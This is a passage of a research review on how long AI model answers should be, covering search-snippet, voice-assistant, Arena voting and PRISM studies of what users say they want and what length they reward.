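People sometimes want a paragraph so they can check the answer. In one part of the study, participants started with the exact answer and could ask for more text before deciding whether to believe it. On average, they wanted less than a paragraph when the source was labeled trusted, and more when it was labeled biased or unknown, although the labels were arbitrary and the text was the same. Some participants wanted to read the text whatever the label, because they didn't trust the computer. The model counts only what a reader learns from an answer, not whether the reader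 can believe it.

The text around an answer can also save people from asking a follow-up question. In another part of the study, participants had to complete sets of related questions as quickly as possible, such as when the Battle of Shiloh took place, in which state, and who won. Those who saw whole documents asked less than half as many questions as those who saw exact answers, but they didn't finish detectably faster. Reading the extra text apparently took up much of the time they saved by asking fewer questions. With 32 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in speed.

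The students were typing factual questions into an unfamiliar system that couldn't follow a conversation, so a follow-up question like "and where was it?" would have failed. Such questions are much easier with a current assistant, which weakens the case for surrounding every fact with a paragraph.

### Matching length to the question

Kaisser and colleagues asked whether people can tell in advance how long an answer should be. For each of 12,790 search queries, three judges chose the best answer length, such as a phrase, a sentence, one or more paragraphs or an article. They mostly chose short answers for queries about numbers and longer ones for advice. But all three agreed on the length for only 18.5 per cent of queries, and no two agreed for 25.2 per cent.

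The researchers then took queries on which all three judges had agreed and found answers in Wikipedia for 146 of them. They made five versions of each answer, from a phrase to a whole article, with the shorter versions contained in the longer ones. New judges rated every version from 0 to 10.

| Length the first judges expected | Average change in rating for each step up in length |
|---|---|
| Phrase | −0.85 |
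| Sentence | −0.55 |
| One or more paragraphs | +0.33 |
| Article | +0.86 |

The same extra text lowered the ratings for some questions and raised them for others. Voters may also reward length in AI answers more for some types of query than for others. The new judges hardly penalised an answer that was one step too long or too short, as the model would predict, because net benefit changes slowly near the best length.

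However, these results cover only the clearest queries. If the first judges disagreed about a query, it probably didn't contain enough information to determine how long the answer should be, so an assistant would have to guess or ask.

Cutrell and Guan (2007), in *What are you looking for?*, measured whether extra text helped people complete search tasks, which ratings don't show. They tracked people's eyes as they used a search engine, and varied the snippet, the short extract under each result, from one line to six or seven. Some tasks asked for a fact, such as when the Titanic sailed and from which port, and others asked for a particular website. According to Kaisser and colleagues, the longest snippets made people 24 seconds faster on average at finding facts but 10 seconds slower at finding websites. The eye tracking suggests that the extra text drew attention away from the web address,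 which was all people needed to find a website.

The benefit seems to depend on the screen. In *What snippet size is needed in mobile web search?*, Kim, Thomas and colleagues (2017) report that long snippets on phones made searches for information slower and no more accurate. People spent longer reading and scrolled more, and snippets of two or three lines worked best. In the model, a small screen raises c, which is a reason to write shorter answers for phones.

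A search snippet helps people choose which page to read, whereas an AI answer usually replaces the page. These studies are therefore more useful as evidence that the best length depends on the task than as a guide to how many words an assistant should write.

### What goes missing when answers are cut

Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023), in *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, studied longer explanations, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask to have complicated things explained simply. Crowdworkers read 1,134 of these explanations and picked out the sentences that directly addressed the question. On average they kept 1.6 out of 6.2 sentences, which made up about a third of the text.

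For 175 of the answers, other people then judged four shortened versions: the selected sentences, the same sentences after a program had edited them to make sense alone, and summaries by two language models. GPT-3's summaries did best, adequately answering the question 68 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the selected sentences. People found the full answers adequate only about 82 per cent of the time, so cutting two-thirds or more of the text lowered that rate by 14 to 21 percentage points.

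Of the 168 full answers that most judges found adequate, 160 had at least one shortened version that was fluent, adequate and faithful to the original. This counts an answer if any of four attempts to shorten it worked, so it doesn't show that any one method would succeed as often. The language models used are also old, and current ones would probably write better summaries.

Sometimes an answer needed only a few more words to be complete. One answer explained car sickness with a sentence beginning "When these parts send conflicting information", which was only partly adequate by itself. Replacing "these parts" with "the eyes, ears, and muscles" added three words and made the sentence a full answer.

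Potluri and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the full answer was adequate but a fluent summary was inadequate or unfaithful. About 60 per cent of these summaries needed a few more sentences, often because the answer gave several reasons and the summary kept only one. Some left out a disclaimer, such as a note that the writer was discussing poverty in the United States. About a quarter of the answers explained something so complicated that shortening them would have required extensive rewriting.

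The model's smooth curve fits such cases badly. Half of a complicated explanation may be almost useless, and a six-word disclaimer may matter more than the paragraph before it. An editor who needs to shorten an answer should cut whole points instead of trimming every part equally.

### Text beyond the minimum

Some questions need so little text that one can write down the shortest good answer and count everything else as surplus. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, published in January 2026. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts of three kinds:

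- 60 empty or unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of smileys, to which the best reply is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement.
- 126 factual questions, such as who wrote *1984*.
- 118 requests for a single line of code or a computer command.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, cutting it until removing anything more would make it wrong or unclear. If they kept disagreeing about the minimum for a prompt, they rewrote or removed it. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters in its answer beyond the minimum, or zero if the answer is no longer than that. The count excludes formatting marks and hidden reasoning. The overall score is the average of the median scores for the three kinds of prompt.

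The leaderboard has 76 entries. Some models appear twice because the researchers ran them with and without extended reasoning. The table gives a selection of the entries, using the run without extended reasoning for any model listed twice.

| Model | Unclear messages | Facts | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
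| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Grok 4 | 129 | 248 | 2 | 126.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the least surplus text. Newer models tended to write more, but the evidence of a trend is weak. The correlation between release date and score was only 0.21 across 57 models, and one that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Models of similar age differ from each other by far more than this trend.

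The same model can also be terse with one kind of prompt and wordy with another. Grok 4 typically added 2 characters to a line of code and 248 to a fact. Many models had trouble with unclear messages. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash described the number's role in a comic novel, chemistry, rainbows and baseball.

The smaller scores are less serious than they look. The minimal answer to a question about the largest planet is "Jupiter". The sentence "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 43 characters longer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have a typical surplus of about 50 characters on facts, which is roughly what answering in a full sentence adds. At the illustrative reading cost, those eight or so extra words reduce the value of a lookup worth 10 by 0.16. GLM-4.5's surplus on code is more serious, since 2,096 characters is several paragraphs.

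The benchmark doesn't measure whether readers wanted the extra text or whether answers are correct. For example, when asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, but then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. The benchmark penalizes the extra characters but not the mistake, which the minimal answer could not have contained.

### Spoken answers

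People can't skim a spoken answer, but they don't always want the shortest one. In *Keep it Short*, Haas, Rietzler and colleagues (2022) had 72 people make eight common requests of a voice assistant, such as asking for the weather or setting a timer. It answered each request in a full sentence and in two shorter styles that used only keywords. People found the keyword answers about as useful and likeable as full sentences, and more efficient, but they didn't prefer any one style overall. They preferred full sentences for the news and, by a small margin, for timers, but liked the briefest confirmation best when switching something on at home.

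Rey, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding User Preferences of Voice Assistant Answer Structures*, found that people strongly preferred full sentences when asking about their own health data. Participants judged these answers efficient even though they took the longest. Rey and colleagues suggest that the context in a full sentence may save a follow-up question, but warn that the study's quiet setting may have affected the results. A person out running might prefer just the number.

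These experiments varied answers by a few words. Lee, Lee and colleagues report in *Not the Same Protector* (August 2026) that current assistants shorten their spoken answers by much more. They gave four assistants the same account of about 120 words, typed or spoken. In it, a distressed person describes a quarrel over a bottle of perfume that ended with a push down the stairs, a bump on the forehead and a scraped elbow. The account doesn't make clear how serious the injuries are. Under British medical guidance, anyone with concerns after a head injury should seek advice, however minor the injury seems, so a good answer would recommend doing so.

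The researchers collected 30 answers from each assistant in each form and counted how many told the person to get medical care.

| Assistant | Median words, text | Median words, voice | Advised medical care, text | Advised medical care, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 | 76 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 404 | 44 | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 | 113 | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 | 42 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

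Gemini's and Grok's spoken answers were about a ninth as long as their written ones. In the model, tripling the burden each word puts on the audience shortened the explanation by less than half. Cutting an answer to a ninth of its length would be right only if hearing a word were more than nine times as burdensome as reading it.

Other protective advice was also rarer in spoken answers. Gemini asked whether the person was safe or hurt in 28 written answers but only 8 spoken ones, and Grok's suggestions to keep away from the other person fell from 21 to 1. Sympathy was left out less often. All 30 of Grok's spoken answers expressed it, including the 20 that left out medical care.

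Some of the missing advice may have been phrased as a question. The researchers counted "do you need to see a doctor?" as checking on the person's safety, not as advice, though it could be a sensible way to start a spoken exchange. GPT checked on safety more often by voice than in text. But Grok did so in only 4 of its 30 spoken answers, so at least 16 neither recommended care nor asked about it.

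Lee and colleagues argue that length alone doesn't explain the loss, because GPT's spoken answers were about as long as its written ones and still omitted the advice nine times. However, they collected GPT's answers through a version of ChatGPT designed for carrying out tasks, which may have affected the result. They also sent the recordings to Google through its programming interface, and all 30 replies recommended medical care in a median of 45 words. This shows that 45 words are enough to include the advice, but a different Gemini model wrote those replies, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the voice app.

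The study used only one story. For Claude or Gemini taken alone, a drop of five answers in thirty would occur by chance about one time in twenty, but the drops for GPT and Grok are too large to dismiss as chance. The study also recorded only whether an answer contained advice, so the results don't show how many people would have acted on it.

For somebody with a head injury, the eight words "Get that bump checked by a doctor today" may matter more than the rest of the answer. A person dazed by a fall may not think to ask whether to see a doctor, so an assistant can't safely leave this advice for a follow-up question.

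## Differences between people who look things up and people who converse

Voters reward longer answers about half as strongly when they have asked for a fact. This figure comes from Search Arena, a part of the Arena voting site where assistants can search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed seven weeks of its data from spring 2025, covering 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes.

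### Looking up a fact

The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula, but added a term for length to the gap between the two scores:

score of A − score of B + β × length difference

The length coefficient (β) measures how much an answer's chance of winning changes with its length when the other measured features stay the same. It was 0.334 across all prompts and 0.156 for factual lookups. If two models are otherwise equal, an answer one unit longer on the researchers' scale would win 58 per cent of the votes overall and 54 per cent for lookups.

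Miroyan and colleagues say this suggests that people prefer less verbose answers for lookups than for other prompts. But the coefficient for lookups is still positive, so the longer answer tended to win there too.

Lookups made up only 19.3 per cent of prompts, even on a site built for search. In the rest, people wanted things such as an analysis, a recommendation or guidance. Answers to lookups averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for analysis.

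The researchers stress that these results are correlational. Nobody lengthened answers at random, so the longer ones may have won because of what they said. The length coefficient would be smaller for lookups if voters reward useful information, because there is less to add to a fact. It would also be smaller if voters like length for its own sake but notice padding more easily when they asked for a date.

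Useful content is a weaker explanation for the results on citations. In about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so both were about equally associated with winning. Voters apparently responded to the presence of a citation without checking it.

Some irrelevant citations would have been hard to catch, because the cited page was on a related subject or the claim went only slightly beyond what the page said. An answer that makes more claims also has room for more citations, relevant or irrelevant, so the extra claims may explain part of both associations.

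The kind of request seems to affect which answer people prefer, whichever site they use. Miroyan and colleagues entered one Gemini model, with and without web search, in both Search Arena and the ordinary Arena. In the ordinary Arena, the two versions did about equally well overall, with 143 wins for search, 156 for no search and 245 ties. But on both sites, voters favoured the version with search for factual lookups.

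### Style as a product feature

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, studies AI models as economists study cars, as products whose features different buyers value differently. The data are votes on English prompts from Arena, then called LMArena, in mid-2024 and mid-2025. In simplified form, the model is

value of an answer = taste for style × style + taste for ability × ability + everything else

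Style includes length, formatting, readability and tone. Ability is mostly a model's scores on standard tests. Each taste consists of an average, an adjustment for the prompt and an adjustment for the person. The table shows the standard deviations of some of these tastes. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Feature | Between people | Between prompts on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
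| Knowledge test scores | 0.05 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| Coding test scores | 0.03 | 0.15 to 0.18 |
| Bold text | 0.62 | 0.05 to 0.09 |
| A table in the answer | 0.97 | 0.19 to 0.30 |

People largely agree about the value of ability, which depends more on what they are asking. They disagree much more about style.

The same is true of length. The average taste for it is 0.68, with a standard deviation between people of 1.05. Suppose two answers differ only in that one is about 1,200 tokens longer, which is one standard deviation of length in these data. Leaving out ties and votes against both, a voter with average tastes would pick the longer answer 66 per cent of the time. A voter whose taste for length is one standard deviation above average would pick it 85 per cent of the time, and one whose taste is one standard deviation below average, 41 per cent.

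On these estimates, about a quarter of voters dislike length on a typical prompt. When Caoui instead assumes that everyone has the same tastes, the coefficient for length falls to 0.09. A weak average preference can therefore hide strong preferences in both directions.

Caoui also estimated how much users gained between July 2024 and July 2025 as better models became available, and how much of that gain came from style. The estimates differ slightly depending on whether people choose the best model for every prompt or stay with one company's models.

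| Type of prompt | Style's share, best model each time | Style's share, one company |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 43.6% | 47.2% |
| Casual conversation | 42.7% | 45.7% |
| Information seeking | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Writing | 35.2% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics | 31.8% | 34.5% |
| Coding | 28.7% | 31.9% |

Style matters least in coding, where a program has to work. Information seeking is much closer to casual conversation than to coding in how much style matters, but the category is broader than Search Arena's lookups because it includes explanations and comparisons. Formatting such as bold text, tables and lists helped most in information seeking and practical guidance. In writing tasks, tables helped little and sometimes put voters off.

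This is the best evidence that people value style as a product feature. Users have also shown that they value it outside the voting site. Caoui notes that after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because users still preferred its style, although GPT-5 was more capable. Those users were choosing an assistant to keep using, so their preference is harder to dismiss than a quick vote.

### What a free vote leaves out

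A vote on LMArena costs nothing. Someone can vote for the more thorough-looking of two travel plans without ever having to follow it.

The voters are also unusual, since many are researchers, engineers and early adopters. Caoui warns that they may notice small differences in formatting more than other people do, which would make the estimated effects too large. Mathematics and coding made up 21 per cent of their prompts. When estimating the gains, Caoui adjusts the mix of topics to match ordinary ChatGPT use, but cannot correct for who the voters are.

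The estimates may count some content as style. Caoui acknowledges that longer answers are often more complete and accurate, so the preference for length is probably partly a preference for completeness. The draft describes a check that counts length as part of ability, but gives no results. If much of the effect of length should be counted as ability, the estimates overstate style's share of the gains.

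Preferring answers for their style can also work against the user. Voters tended to rate tentative answers lower on every topic. Some of those answers were probably needlessly vague, but others may have been tentative for good reason. Hosking and colleagues found that cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones.

The split between people and prompts is less certain than the table suggests. The full data set has about 242,000 comparisons from 165,000 users or sessions, roughly one and a half each. The 2025 data don't link one person's sessions, so someone who wanted a short answer on Tuesday and a long one on Wednesday would count as two people with different tastes. Caoui infers differences between people mainly from how choices shift when an AI model is compared with different rivals. The statistical model represents each prompt with only three numbers, so anything about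 the request that they miss could look like a difference between people.

### When the assistant talks more

Neither site records much conversation. Only 22.4 per cent of Search Arena conversations went beyond one exchange, and those on LMArena averaged 1.3 turns.

Abukar, Zhai and Fu (2026), in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*, studied longer exchanges. They had 26 people plan a trip to Turkey, choose a phone and check claims about a detox diet, using a different assistant for each task. All three assistants were GPT-4.1, but one was instructed to be energetic and sociable, one structured and careful, and one neutral.

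| Assistant | Its words per turn | User's share of the words | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energetic | 146 | 15.5% | 4.2 |
| Neutral | 115 | 18.8% | 4.3 |
| Careful | 90 | 21.0% | 4.9 |

Users contributed the smallest share of the words with the assistant that had the longest turns, apparently because it wrote more rather than because they wrote less. The averages imply that users wrote roughly 27 words per turn with the energetic and neutral assistants and 24 with the careful one, which comes to between 112 and 116 words per conversation with each of the three.

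Much longer answers might still lead people to say less. In early trials, very complete answers tended to deliver everything at once, leaving users fewer chances to clarify or correct what they wanted. Abukar and colleagues therefore told all three assistants to keep their early turns concise, so the main study couldn't test the effect of much longer answers.

The assistant people trusted most, on average, changed with the task: the energetic one for the trip, the neutral one for the phone and the careful one for the diet. The assistant with the longest turns was trusted most in one task, and the one with the shortest turns in another. But the assistants differed in much more than length, and only about nine people tried each combination of task and assistant. Most participants were young men, many of them in computing.

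Personality didn't reliably predict how much people wrote or how many questions they asked. But people who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to trust the energetic assistant more than the careful one.

One participant's comments show how a preference can change from task to task. This person praised the energetic assistant's follow-up questions while planning the trip, but on the diet task praised the neutral assistant for keeping such questions to a minimum and "not overloading my brain".

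### The same task with different simulated users

Changing only the user while keeping the task fixed is hard with real people. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulated users. A language model played each user from a private description, and the assistant could learn the user's preferences only through the conversation. In five of the six subject areas, all users working on a task with a given assistant started from the same first reply.

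The exception was mathematics, where each student had a separate opening exchange. Assistants scored 75.3 out of 100 for respecting the preferences of students who wanted hints first, and 86.6 for those who wanted a demonstration. In the clearest example of too much help, a student who had asked for a hint received the whole setup and had only the final calculation left to do. The setup was correct and another student might have wanted it, but it was too much for this student at that point.

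In the travel results, assistants scored 97.7 for meeting the needs of a sceptical traveller who liked comparisons, but only 63.9 for one who wanted concise, direct exchanges. Most of the low score has little to do with length. The simulated traveller stated its two main preferences, for concise replies and for the answer first, in only 13.5 and 2.3 per cent of the cases where they applied. It far more often asked for a reason and a chance to respond before an irrevocable choice, and assistants often failed to provide these.

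Deng and colleagues also gave each conversation a pass if the assistant met all of the traveller's most important needs. Pass rates were higher for short replies, but partly because of which conversations received a verdict. Only 29.6 per cent of the main travel conversations with a described user received one, and 58 per cent of those involved the sceptical traveller. This is too little evidence to conclude that shorter replies serve people better.

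The judging is another problem because, for 19 of the 20 assistants, the same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the travellers, judged whether the assistant had met their needs and checked whether the travellers had stayed in character. Luna was also one of the assistants tested. Language models tend to favour their own writing, and OpenAI's models took the first four places for meeting users' needs across all subjects.

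The simulated users have a more basic limitation when the question is about length. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, or read an answer on a phone while walking. It can complain about a long answer if its description suggests it should, but reading the extra words takes it no effort, and that effort is the main reason a person might want a shorter answer.

### People, tasks or moments

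Mostly, the same people both look things up and converse. The most consistent evidence is that preferences vary with the task. Length mattered less in lookups, tables were useful for information but not for writing, and people trusted different assistants for trips than for diets.

How much people like length and formatting probably also varies from person to person, perhaps more than it varies from task to task. But Caoui's estimates can't separate a person's lasting taste from what they needed that day. Separating the two requires many ratings by the same person on different tasks. PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, partly provides these.

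Differences between moments in one conversation are the least studied, though they may be large. A student who wants a hint now may want the full solution to the same problem after two failed attempts. Researchers could measure this by randomly varying answer length at different points in a conversation and recording what the user does next.

For now, an assistant has good reason to judge how long an answer should be first by the request and then by what the user has said in the conversation. Participants in Abukar and colleagues' study strongly favoured being able to choose an assistant's style, and they liked the idea of automatic adaptation almost as much.

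## What people say about length and what they reward

The qualities people say they want in an assistant's answers in general (their stated preference) don't always match the ones they reward through their ratings and choices (their revealed preference). Preference training mostly follows the ratings.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what people said they valued in AI answers and how the same people rated them. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries first used sliders to show how much they cared about various qualities, such as whether an AI model "produces factual and informative responses". They then held about six conversations each, and used a slider to score up to four models' answers to each opening message out of 100. Afterwards they rated the qualities of their favourite answer, gave reasons for choosing it and commented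 on the conversation in their own words.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Chen and colleagues reanalysed these ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 29,347 opening answers that 1,396 participants had rated. The answers came from 21 models. The researchers compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt. Suppose one participant gives the short egg answer 50 and the useful one 70, while a more generous participant gives them 80 and 100. Both gaps are 20 points, so the difference in generosity drops out. In simplified form, the model is

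rating = level for the conversation + β₁ × length + β₂ × lists and headings + … + model + screen position

The dots stand for ten other features of the text. The term for the model keeps the estimated effect of length from being inflated just because better models write more. It doesn't correct for a model writing more on the subjects it knows best.

The table shows how many rating points went with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features. Length is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20 to 40 words counts as much as going from 40 to 80.

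| Feature | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Density of names and numbers | −0.51 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest coefficient of the twelve features, at 5.56 points, but this is only about a tenth of the typical 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation. Adding all twelve features raised the share of variation the model explained from 19.5 to 25.6 per cent, so most of the differences in ratings came from something else.

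Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. The length coefficient was still positive but fell to 1.84.

### Why longer answers seemed more factual

Participants saw their favourite answer as more factual and informative when it was longer than its rivals. Perceived factuality was 0.09 standard deviations higher for each extra standard deviation of length, but 0.01 higher for each extra standard deviation in the density of names and numbers, which Chen and colleagues used as a rough measure of factual content.

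Density is the number of names and numbers per 100 words, so at the same density an answer twice as long contains twice as many. People may therefore have preferred longer answers for the extra information, rather than mistaking length for facts. Density doesn't measure accuracy, since "16 minutes" scores as well as "6 minutes" for a soft-boiled egg.

Liking an answer may also have made it seem more factual, because participants judged factuality after the conversation and only for the answer they had already picked.

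### Requests for shorter and longer answers

None of the sliders concerned length, so Chen and colleagues tested whether people's stated priorities predicted how much they rewarded it. Relative priorities had no detectable effect. For example, people who ranked factuality above other qualities didn't reward length noticeably more or less than anyone else. When the researchers used the raw importance scores instead, people who cared more about an AI reflecting their values rewarded length less. Nobody had predicted this, so it needs confirming in other data.

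Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect complaints such as "too wordy" and requests such as "more detail" in participants' written comments. By this count, 7 per cent of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24 per cent asked for longer ones at least once.

Both figures are probably much too low. An independent reader checked a sample of comments, and the results suggest the rules caught only 22 per cent of requests for shorter answers and 18 per cent of requests for longer ones. The rules missed indirect requests, such as those asking for more examples. About a quarter of the comments they flagged were false alarms.

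Even this crude measure predicted ratings. A participant who asked for shorter answers in one of five other conversations would have an estimated length coefficient about 2.5 points lower than one who asked for longer answers in one of five. Because the average coefficient was 5.56, the first participant would probably still reward length, but less than the second.

The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. But requests in the same conversation did not detectably predict its ratings, possibly because the comments covered the whole conversation while the ratings concerned the opening answers.

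Researchers can also ask about length directly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives annotators a scale for verbosity relative to what the prompt calls for. A bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement and an explanation is verbose. Annotators apply the scale the same way to rambling and useful detail, so it measures how long an answer seems separately from how good it is.

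An assistant that takes a general request for brevity too literally can leave out things the user needs. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) gave five models a saved note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". The share of answers that left out a critical point rose for all five, from 4 to 14 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 16 to 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### Valuing long answers but skimming them

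People may also praise long answers that they don't read in full. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people while they asked assistants about their own health. In one round, 11 people tried an ordinary assistant and one that Google had tuned to ask clarifying questions along with its answers. Only one of ten participants directly answered those questions. Some hadn't noticed them, others didn't think they mattered, and one thought they were rhetorical.

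Participants often scanned the longer answers for relevant information. But when interviewers asked about length, participants tended to say they valued longer, more comprehensive answers.

These statements may still be true. People can be glad to have a long answer and read only the part they need, as they do with a reference book. But they may miss something else, in this case questions that could have made the advice more relevant. People didn't seem to mind the questions themselves, since in an earlier round eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer.

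The study is weak evidence that length caused people to miss the questions. Nearly everyone answered them in the earlier round, but that round covered only the causes of symptoms. In the later round, the questions sometimes appeared in the middle of an answer and sometimes at the end. The paper is also inconsistent about which assistant wrote the long answers. In the results section, it is the ordinary assistant, but the discussion attributes the missed questions to long answers from the assistant that asked them.

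Sayres and colleagues then put the questions and the answer in separate columns and tested the new design on 130 people. Participants found the redesigned assistant more helpful than the ordinary one, but on average had no clear preference for which to use next time. The two assistants differed in both behaviour and layout, so the test doesn't show how much the layout helped.

### Do people know what they reward?

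Stated priorities predict ratings poorly. This may be because people don't know what drives their ratings, because researchers measured the wrong things, or because people want different things in different conversations.

Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about why they make their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

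Wu also tested this kind of self-knowledge with AI answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants did not report 91 per cent of these swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then, after the swap, praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

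Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing, since 40 per cent showed some form of awareness. The experiment also wasn't about length, but it shows that a plausible reason for a choice is poor evidence of what caused it.

PRISM participants' reasons for choosing an answer closely matched the qualities they saw in it. For example, people who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually rated it as factual. Their reasons had little connection with the answer's length. They may have described their impressions correctly without knowing that length had helped create them.

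The PRISM researchers never asked people whether they knew they were rewarding length, so the study can't show that people were unaware of it. The comments suggest that at least some were aware, since those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight.

### Whether the researchers measured the right qualities

Chen and colleagues found better evidence that the problem lay in the measures. If people who value factuality act on it, they should rate factual answers higher. But the density of names and numbers in an answer barely matches how factual readers think it is, so a test based on that density could miss the connection.

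The researchers therefore replaced each text measure with the model's reputation. They measured a model's reputation for a quality by how well half the participants thought it did, then tested whether people in the other half who valued that quality highly gave the model higher ratings. The average link between priorities and ratings was 0.00 with the text measures and 0.85 with reputations. When the researchers paired priorities with the wrong qualities, such as safety with creativity, the link disappeared.

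Stated priorities therefore give some indication of what people reward. Part of the improvement may come from averaging, because a reputation based on many people's views is steadier than a measure of one text. A reputation for being factual is also different from accuracy, and a model might get one by writing longer answers, so the result doesn't rule out a bias towards length.

### How much depends on the conversation

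Preferences about length also varied with the request. The length coefficient was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in those where participants could discuss anything, and it rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Someone who writes a long message about abortion may reasonably want a fuller reply than someone who asks for a recipe.

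PRISM has several conversations per person, so Chen and colleagues could estimate how much preferences vary between people and how much they vary between one person's conversations. For length, the average coefficient was 0.23, in favour of longer answers, and both kinds of variation had a standard deviation of 0.17. If both follow a bell curve, about 9 per cent of people would generally prefer shorter answers, but people would prefer them in about 17 per cent of conversations.

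People's stated preferences seem more stable. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025 and showed them what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But it is easy to agree with one's own general statement, and such statements rarely determine how long a particular answer should be.

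Six conversations were too few to learn one person's taste. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations in half, the length coefficients from the two halves were almost unrelated. Their general model was right 65.8 per cent of the time when predicting which of two answers a participant would rate higher, and adding the most useful personal information raised that by only 0.13 percentage points.

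More choices per person should make it easier to learn their tastes. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) simulated users who each made 40 choices between answers. Learning from these choices gave 58 per cent of the extra benefit of knowing each user's tastes perfectly. But the simulated users had fixed tastes, and real people's tastes may be harder to learn.

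### Short answers from 2023

The median answer in the PRISM reanalysis had 57 words. The original researchers had told the models to use no more than 50, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings, and 12.9 per cent of the answers stopped mid-sentence because they reached a technical limit. Many answers were probably too short for the question, especially on controversial topics. If so, it made sense that people rewarded length and that more of them asked for longer answers than for shorter ones.

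In the 2025 follow-up, an extra 100 characters in an opening answer went with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. If four answers were otherwise equally attractive, making one 100 characters longer would raise its chance of being chosen from 25 to 34 per cent. These answers were also short, averaging between 262 and 355 characters depending on the model, so the study doesn't settle what happens with longer ones.

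Answers on the Arena voting site in 2024 and 2025 averaged 800 tokens, or about 600 words, according to Fradkin and colleagues. A 57-word answer, at roughly 75 tokens, would be among the shortest tenth. Someone who wants an answer longer than 57 words may well want one shorter than the average.

Votes on full-length French answers still favour length, but only slightly once researchers adjust for other features. *What Wins a Vote?* analysed 127,092 votes and found that one standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3 per cent higher odds of winning. An answer that much longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 52 per cent of the time. Some of the other features, such as the share of distinct words, change automatically as a text gets longer, so this figure may not capture the whole effect of length.

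## Whether longer answers leave people better off

People may favor a longer answer even when it leaves them no better off. To find out whether the extra words helped, researchers have to measure what people do with the answer, or at least how accurately they judge it.

### Outcomes that count

The most direct measure of whether a longer answer helps is whether the reader makes the correct decision, such as taking a soft-boiled egg out after six minutes. Another is whether the reader catches errors, such as an instruction to boil that egg for sixteen minutes. A count of errors caught means little without a count of correct answers rejected, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Time also matters, since a slightly better decision may not be worth an extra five minutes of reading.

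Confidence is harder to score. Ideally, people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer are right nine times in ten. To measure how far they fall short, researchers group answers by the confidence people gave them:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the answers × gap between average confidence and share correct)

Suppose a cook reads ten answers and is 90 per cent sure that each of the first five is right and 60 per cent sure of each of the other five. If four of the first five and two of the other five are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points. Each group holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 points.

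Confidence should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Discrimination measures this as the chance that the cook was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Here it is 0.71, counting ties as half, and guessing would give 0.5. A cook who was 60 per cent sure of each of the ten answers would have no calibration error, because six of the ten are right, but could not tell which six to follow.

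### Confidence without better judgement

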